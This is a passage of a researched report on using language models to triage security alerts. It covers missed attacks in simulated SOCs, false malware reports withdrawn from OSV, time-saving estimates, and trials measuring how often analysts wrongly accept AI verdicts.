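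Extra alerts also take up analysts' time. Canale grouped the alerts on one person, device or service within 24 hours into a file for the analyst to open. The recommended design produced 4.3 files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 for a simpler version.

The results were weaker on new data. On three runs that Canale generated after settling the design, analysts received 57% of the attacks, and Gemini failed to pass on four. In the original runs, the system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules but only 17% of attacks of the held-out types. Because the language model reviews only alerts, a better model could not recover attacks that never raise one.

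Replacing Gemini with the small model, trained once on the example answers, lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on a verdict. The small model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped it from closing an alert.

### How far the simulation carries over

Canale's experiments show that a model can remove most false alarms and still lose a large share of the attacks, and they help identify which part of the design is responsible. The simulator let Canale change one component while keeping the same attacks and logs. It also recorded every attack, including those that nothing detected, which a real SOC would never have labels for.

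Canale treats the favourable results as best cases because the two-day runs had about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, and every system recorded its activity unless an experiment removed the logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detection stages found the activity of a red team (testers playing the attackers) only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

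The simulator probably didn't cause the tendency to dismiss attacks, though. The five agent designs dismissed attacks in replayed logs, and the Claude models in CrowdStrike's test dismissed them in customer alerts.

### False malware reports outside the SOC

When a detector feeds a shared database, one false positive can interrupt work at many organisations. OSV is a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. On 26 May 2026 it withdrew 157 malware reports that had come from Amazon Inspector, an AWS scanning service, according to *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives Hit npm*. Gooding wrote the article for Socket, a security company that also detects malicious packages.

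The original entries are still public. OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) lists version 0.136.3 of FastAPI, a popular Python web framework, as malicious. The report entered the shared dataset at 05:52 UTC on 26 May and was withdrawn at 13:04, just over seven hours later. OSV's *MAL-2026-4628* (2026), which covers the npm package open-agents-ai, was withdrawn after about 13 hours.

The case against FastAPI was that its new version added an optional dependency, `fastar`, whose name resembled FastAPI's and which the README didn't mention. The entry treats this as an attack route "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains". An undocumented dependency is a reason to inspect the package, but the entry contains no evidence of malicious code in `fastar`.

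Gooding reports that the false entries caused builds to fail, triggered incident responses, and left maintainers to prove that their software was clean. Withdrawing the entries in bulk also removed some correct warnings. Paul McCarty, a host of the OpenSourceMalware show, said two days later that he had found between 8 and 15 real malicious packages among the 157 withdrawn entries (5% to 10%), and that AWS had begun restoring some entries.

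None of the AWS statements cited here confirm that a language model was the cause. According to McCarty, an AWS engineer blamed new detection rules that were too sensitive. McCarty's co-host understood that a language model had generated the reports and thought such models were common in malware detection, but neither host cited confirmation from AWS.

An earlier AWS post, *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm*, describes three stages of analysis: pattern-matching rules, running the package, and "AI and machine learning models". AWS also wrote that it had deployed a rule "paired with AI" in October 2025. A language model could have been involved, but the FastAPI entry can't count as a documented language-model error.

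The accounts also differ on human review. AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research* describes expert analysts working alongside the automated system, while a summary of Socket's report describes the feed as having no human validation. The open-agents-ai entry covers ten versions that entered the dataset within 1.2 seconds, so nobody was reading them one by one as they entered, although someone could have read them earlier. As of 13 May, AWS's documentation listed 12 malicious Python packages, all found that week, compared with more than 188,000 from npm. AWS had barely begun reporting Python packages when it flagged FastAPI, which fits the explanation about new rules.

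An organisation could avoid such disruptions by waiting for a person to confirm each report before blocking a package, but it would be exposed to malicious packages while it waited. In September 2025, attackers added malicious code to 18 npm packages that together had about two billion weekly downloads. According to AWS, the malicious versions were available for only a couple of hours, so a seven-hour wait for confirmation would have ended after the attack was over.

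### Time saved and time spent checking

Language models can save analysts time, though several of the measurements come from people with a stake in the tool. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an assistant they built for a university SOC using the open model gpt-oss. It searches logs and other tools, then drafts a report for the analyst to check. The two researchers working as entry-level analysts timed themselves on eight real tickets, once by hand and once with the assistant.

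The reported time saving is about 40%. The published times add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 minutes with the assistant, a saving of 36%, or 4.7 minutes per ticket. But anyone handling a ticket for the second time already knew the case. The saving was 56% on tickets where the assistant was used second and 4% where it was used first. First attempts averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the assistant, a 37% difference, but those averages come from two different sets of four tickets.

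Larger studies also report time savings. Casoria and colleagues cite a trial in which people using a model worked 22% to 26% faster, although experts were about 26% slower on one task. They also cite a study of hundreds of organisations that found resolution times about 30% shorter but couldn't establish that the model was the cause. Ndichu and colleagues caution that Microsoft's trial of its own Security Copilot was unblinded.

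Mistakes reduce these savings. In the university SOC, a ticket took an average of 13.1 minutes by hand and 8.5 with the assistant. If an analyst rejects a share $e$ of the assistant's reports and redoes those tickets by hand, the average time becomes 8.5 + 13.1$e$ minutes. The saving disappears when $e$ reaches about 36%. This estimate counts only the mistakes analysts notice. When an analyst accepts a wrong report, the assistant still saves time, but the attack remains in place.

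Casoria and colleagues included checking and rework in an economic model of a SOC and ran it many times, varying the assumptions about accuracy, wages and prices. Most set-ups lost money. With the most accurate AI models and low uncertainty, a SOC could invest about 10% of its existing operating costs and still expect a net gain. Removing the cost of redoing wrong work raised that figure to 20%. Letting the AI model work unsupervised raised it to between 80% and 90%.

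Most of the potential saving therefore comes from not checking the detector's verdicts. But the model assumes the finished work is as good as human analysts' work, so it doesn't include the cost of an intrusion that an unsupervised detector dismissed. For the 10,000 alerts from the start of this section, leaving the 9,415 unflagged ones unread saves about 2,060 hours, at 13.1 minutes each. Having analysts read all 10,000 with an assistant saves about 780 hours. Not reading the unflagged alerts saves about 1,280 more hours but leaves ten attack alerts unread, or one for every 128 extra hours saved.

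Acting on verdicts automatically has a similar drawback. When Canale let the model's verdicts trigger containment, such as cutting off a compromised machine, the system contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with six human reviews a day. Two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. With a person reviewing every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, but it took a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day.

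Having a model check its own work is cheaper than paying a person to do it, but it can make the verdicts worse. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, one design that reviewed and revised its own decisions corrected 16 wrong ones but made 79 right ones wrong. Another, which wrote questions to check its own decisions, corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong. Both mostly reinterpreted evidence they already had. AIDA instead has one agent challenge the proposed decision in a separate context, while another judges the dispute and can ask for more evidence. The judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and reversed no right ones, although the researchers tested it on only one attack scenario.

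## Do analysts notice when the model is wrong?

Analysts often don't notice, especially when the model calls an attack harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial in which professional analysts sorted phishing emails from harmless ones. When the model wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the verdict. When the model wrongly called a harmless email malicious, seeing the verdict made no clear difference.

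### Overreliance and underuse

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and it leads to two kinds of error. An analyst may act on a wrong verdict, for example by disconnecting a healthy server because the detector labeled its traffic malicious. An analyst may also miss an attack because the detector labeled it benign or never flagged it. The server's owner will probably complain about the first error, but the second can stay hidden until the attacker does something visible.

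Underuse is the opposite failure, in which an analyst ignores correct output. False alarms encourage it. If only 2 in 100 of a detector's alarms are real, an analyst who dismisses them all will be right about 98% of them but will miss every attack the detector finds. The same analyst can still assume there is no attack when the detector raises no alarm.

### A trial with planted errors

Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the company's Phishing Triage Agent with 167 outside analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 had no AI help. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a short reason for each. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but saw no verdicts.

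The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. Each queue included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. The reasons given for these false verdicts were plausible. For example, the reason given for a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 came from the agent's analysis of a genuine Microsoft 365 message, and nothing in that reason obviously contradicted the malicious email.

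| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts' error rate without the verdict | Analysts' error rate with the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |

Each analyst judged only one malicious email with a false verdict, so the 46% and 17% represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The true difference could plausibly be from 13 to 46 percentage points. The group without verdicts also saw its emails in random order, so sorting may explain part of the difference.

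The trial was too small to establish Bono's conclusion that analysts were not accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny, though that conclusion may be right. By the same calculation, a false "malicious" verdict could have raised the error rate by as much as 24 percentage points. Analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so they had a reason to call doubtful emails malicious whatever the agent's verdict.

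The result is probably lopsided because a "malicious" verdict gives analysts something to look for, while a "harmless" verdict suggests that there is nothing to find. Analysts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email with the agent's help, compared with 1.9 minutes without it, and seem to have spent less time on harmless ones. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only if they are in minutes.) Liu and Gao similarly found that false assurances about source code misled language models more than false alarms did.

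The agent's verdicts prevented some mistakes and caused others. Suppose it labels 100 emails harmless and is right about 95 of them, the accuracy that Bono told analysts to expect. At the measured rates, analysts without the verdicts would wrongly flag about 33 of the harmless emails and miss about one of the five malicious ones. Analysts with the verdicts would wrongly flag about 13 and miss two or three. The verdicts would therefore prevent about 20 false alarms but lead analysts to miss one or two more attacks.

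Microsoft's product closed such emails without showing them to anyone. Bono supports this policy partly because analysts tend to agree with "harmless" verdicts anyway. But analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of the attacks. In the example, reading all 100 emails would take about three hours and catch two or three attacks that automatic closing would miss.

### Students and other non-experts

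Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 participants, none of them professional analysts. Of these, 34 judged emails with help from Llama2-7B and 24 judged network traffic with help from GPT-4, both now old models. The help was useful overall, and on network traffic it raised the share of attacks people caught from 59% to 75%.

People corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases. They kept a wrong answer despite good advice (underuse) in 14 cases and gave up a right answer for wrong advice (overreliance) in 8. Underuse was more common in the raw counts, but the models gave wrong answers only about a tenth of the time, so people had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

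Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (September 2025) reported that model support improved accuracy but could also lead to overreliance. It appears to describe a small study by Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*. They ran two focus groups of master's students, 11 working without a model and 10 using any language model they liked. On one legitimate email, 18% of the students without a model answered correctly, compared with 88% of those with one. On a hard question about choosing a defence, several students with a model chose the wrong defence.

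The results on the hard question are weak evidence of overreliance. Students didn't always use the model when they could, so some of the wrong answers may have been their own. The groups were also tiny and differed in average age by more than four years. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that psychologically resilient people benefit more from using a model, because resilience correlated with accuracy at 0.86 in the group with models and 0.49 in the group without. In groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

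### What working analysts report and do

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts asked for help with commands in about 31% of the questions, usually to find out what a command did, and for help with writing in 22%, while 11% were about code. They asked whether something was malicious or a threat in only about 4% of the questions, or some 120.

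Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations. But the analysts also had little reason to ask for a verdict. The model had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. GPT-4's explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behavior, so analysts could get a judgement without asking for one. A detector that labels every alert gives analysts a verdict whether or not they want it, so the 4% is a poor guide to how they would treat its verdicts.

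The team didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether analysts believed them, but it found hints that some analysts underused the model. One stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped as soon as it refused a request. Two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations centres at 17 organisations and asked each to rate five risks: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leakage and overreliance. Overreliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because people feared missed attacks.

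A few analysts admitted that they didn't always check the model's output. One SOC manager said this habit could form after the model had worked well for a while, as people skipped one review because it was easier, then skipped more, until the model was making decisions that nobody had approved. Others blamed time pressure, fatigue and inexperience. Some thought that only experts can reliably spot the model's errors, which is a problem because junior analysts stand to gain the most from its help.

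These ratings show what practitioners fear, not how often it happens. The researchers chose the five risks, and the interviewees had volunteered for a study about language models. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined unprompted comments in 892 Reddit posts about security work. Posters mostly described using models to help them make their own decisions. They rarely let the models act alone, partly because the output was unreliable and took time to check. The team couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and 863 of the posts came from one forum.

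None of these studies measured how often analysts accept a wrong triage verdict in live work under time pressure. Bono's trial came closest, because the analysts' pay depended partly on speed, but they judged a prepared set of emails. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare junior and senior analysts triaging alerts under time pressure, with and without a model.

### Why a written reason can make a wrong answer more convincing

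An analyst who sees only the label "benign" has to work out why the alert might be harmless, and may find a problem while doing so. A written reason removes that step, and if it reads smoothly and mentions real details, the analyst may mistake it for a finished investigation.

Wrong answers can be detailed. In the email test by Tariq and colleagues, 98% of the model's answers referred to specific parts of the email and 9% of its answers were wrong, so most of the wrong answers must have referred to specific parts too. The odds of people following the model's advice were also almost five times as high when it used definite language (regression coefficient 1.57, p = 0.026). Definite answers may have been right more often, so following them wasn't always a mistake.

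Bono's analysts received the verdict and the reason together, so the trial can't show how much of the harm came from the reason. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) cites general research on explainable AI, which suggests that people can trust a model too much when it seems easy to interpret, even if its predictions are unreliable.

A detector's reason is most useful when checking it is much quicker than investigating the alert from scratch. Suppose a detector flags a command as malicious because it contains an encoded web address that doesn't belong to the company. An analyst can decode the address and look it up in about a minute. If it is the company's update server, the detector's mistake is obvious.

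The reasons for closing the PowerPoint alert were harder to use in this way because they were circumstantial. An analyst who confirmed them might become more confident without having tested the verdict.

Practitioners disagree about how much explanations help. Many of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted reasons and sources so that they could check the model's work. Others warned that its citations are sometimes unreliable and that it can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer.

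### Judging first and seeing the evidence

One remedy is for analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's. According to Singh and colleagues, research on human–AI decisions outside security suggests that delaying the AI's output can reduce overreliance but may also lead people to underuse good advice. The delay also uses up much of the time the model was meant to save, because the analyst must first investigate each alert alone.

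A SOC could limit this to a random tenth of its alerts. It could then compare each analyst's first and final answers with the eventual outcome to see how often the model's advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

Another option is to link each claim to the log events behind it. Singh and colleagues recommend showing evidence without a label in most investigations, based on what analysts asked for. They didn't test whether this improves accuracy. In Bono's trial, analysts could open the full text of each email, a list of its links and screenshots of the pages they led to. Those who saw a false "harmless" verdict still missed nearly half of the attacks, so making the evidence available isn't enough to ensure that analysts notice a wrong verdict.

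### Showing how confident the model is

Bono told analysts that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were right, which matched the 19 of 20 and 4 of 5 in their queues. The 95% figure made it reasonable to agree with a "harmless" verdict, but it was the same for every "harmless" email, so it couldn't help analysts find the wrong one. A separate confidence score for each email might help more, if wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores.

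Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing analysts a calibrated probability of attack, a warning when the model is uncertain, and a recommendation based on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the display recommends escalating an alert whenever the probability is at least 1/11, or about 0.09.

They report much lower losses with this display than with an ordinary one, but they simulated the analysts. These escalated at 0.7 with ordinary confidence scores and followed the recommendation with the new display. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of a lower threshold but doesn't test whether real analysts would accept it. One of the safeguards also has no effect at these costs, because it escalates uncertain alerts, with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, that the 0.09 threshold has already escalated.

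### Planted cases and audits

A SOC can measure overreliance as Bono did, by giving known attacks a false "benign" verdict and counting how many its analysts miss. If they miss 9 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 26% to 66%, so a small test gives only a rough estimate. The SOC can also measure underuse, by planting attacks with a correct "malicious" verdict and counting how many its analysts dismiss.

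The results may depend on how often the SOC plants a case. One in 20 of the "harmless" verdicts in Bono's queues was wrong, and analysts who see a mistake only once in 2,000 verdicts may check less carefully. Bono used planted errors to measure performance but didn't test whether they make analysts more careful with other cases.

Audits of closed alerts can reveal misses, but the auditor shouldn't see the model's verdict or its reason. Suppose 18 of 200 sampled closures were attacks, which is close to the error rate on CrowdStrike's later alerts. If auditors did as well as Bono's analysts, they would find about 15 of the attacks without seeing the verdicts, but only about 10 if they saw them. Assuming a further check removes any false alarms, the SOC would estimate its rate of wrong closures at 7.5% in the first case and 5% in the second, when the true rate is 9%.

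### When a human in the loop can't check

Most of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted a person to check the model's output before it takes effect. Such a check protects a SOC only if that person has the time and data to find mistakes. Suppose an analyst has to approve 240 verdicts in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, working through a ticket by hand took about 13 minutes. At that speed, the analyst could check about 37 of the verdicts and would have to approve the rest without investigating them.

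More time won't help an analyst who has only the information the model had. Someone who could examine the machine itself might settle the PowerPoint case quickly.

A second reviewer may also add less protection than expected. If two analysts each miss 17% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same attack about 3% of the time. If both see a false "benign" verdict and each misses 46%, both will miss the same attack at least 21% of the time, and probably more often because the same plausible reason can mislead them both. Pekaric and colleagues cite research outside security in which giving everyone the same AI advice made their judgements more similar and their combined answers less accurate.

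Requiring a person's approval also affects who gets blamed for mistakes. Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system, and one security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would be responsible for a mistake. If analysts are to be responsible, the SOC has to limit how many verdicts each one reviews and give them access to the machines and logs behind the alerts.
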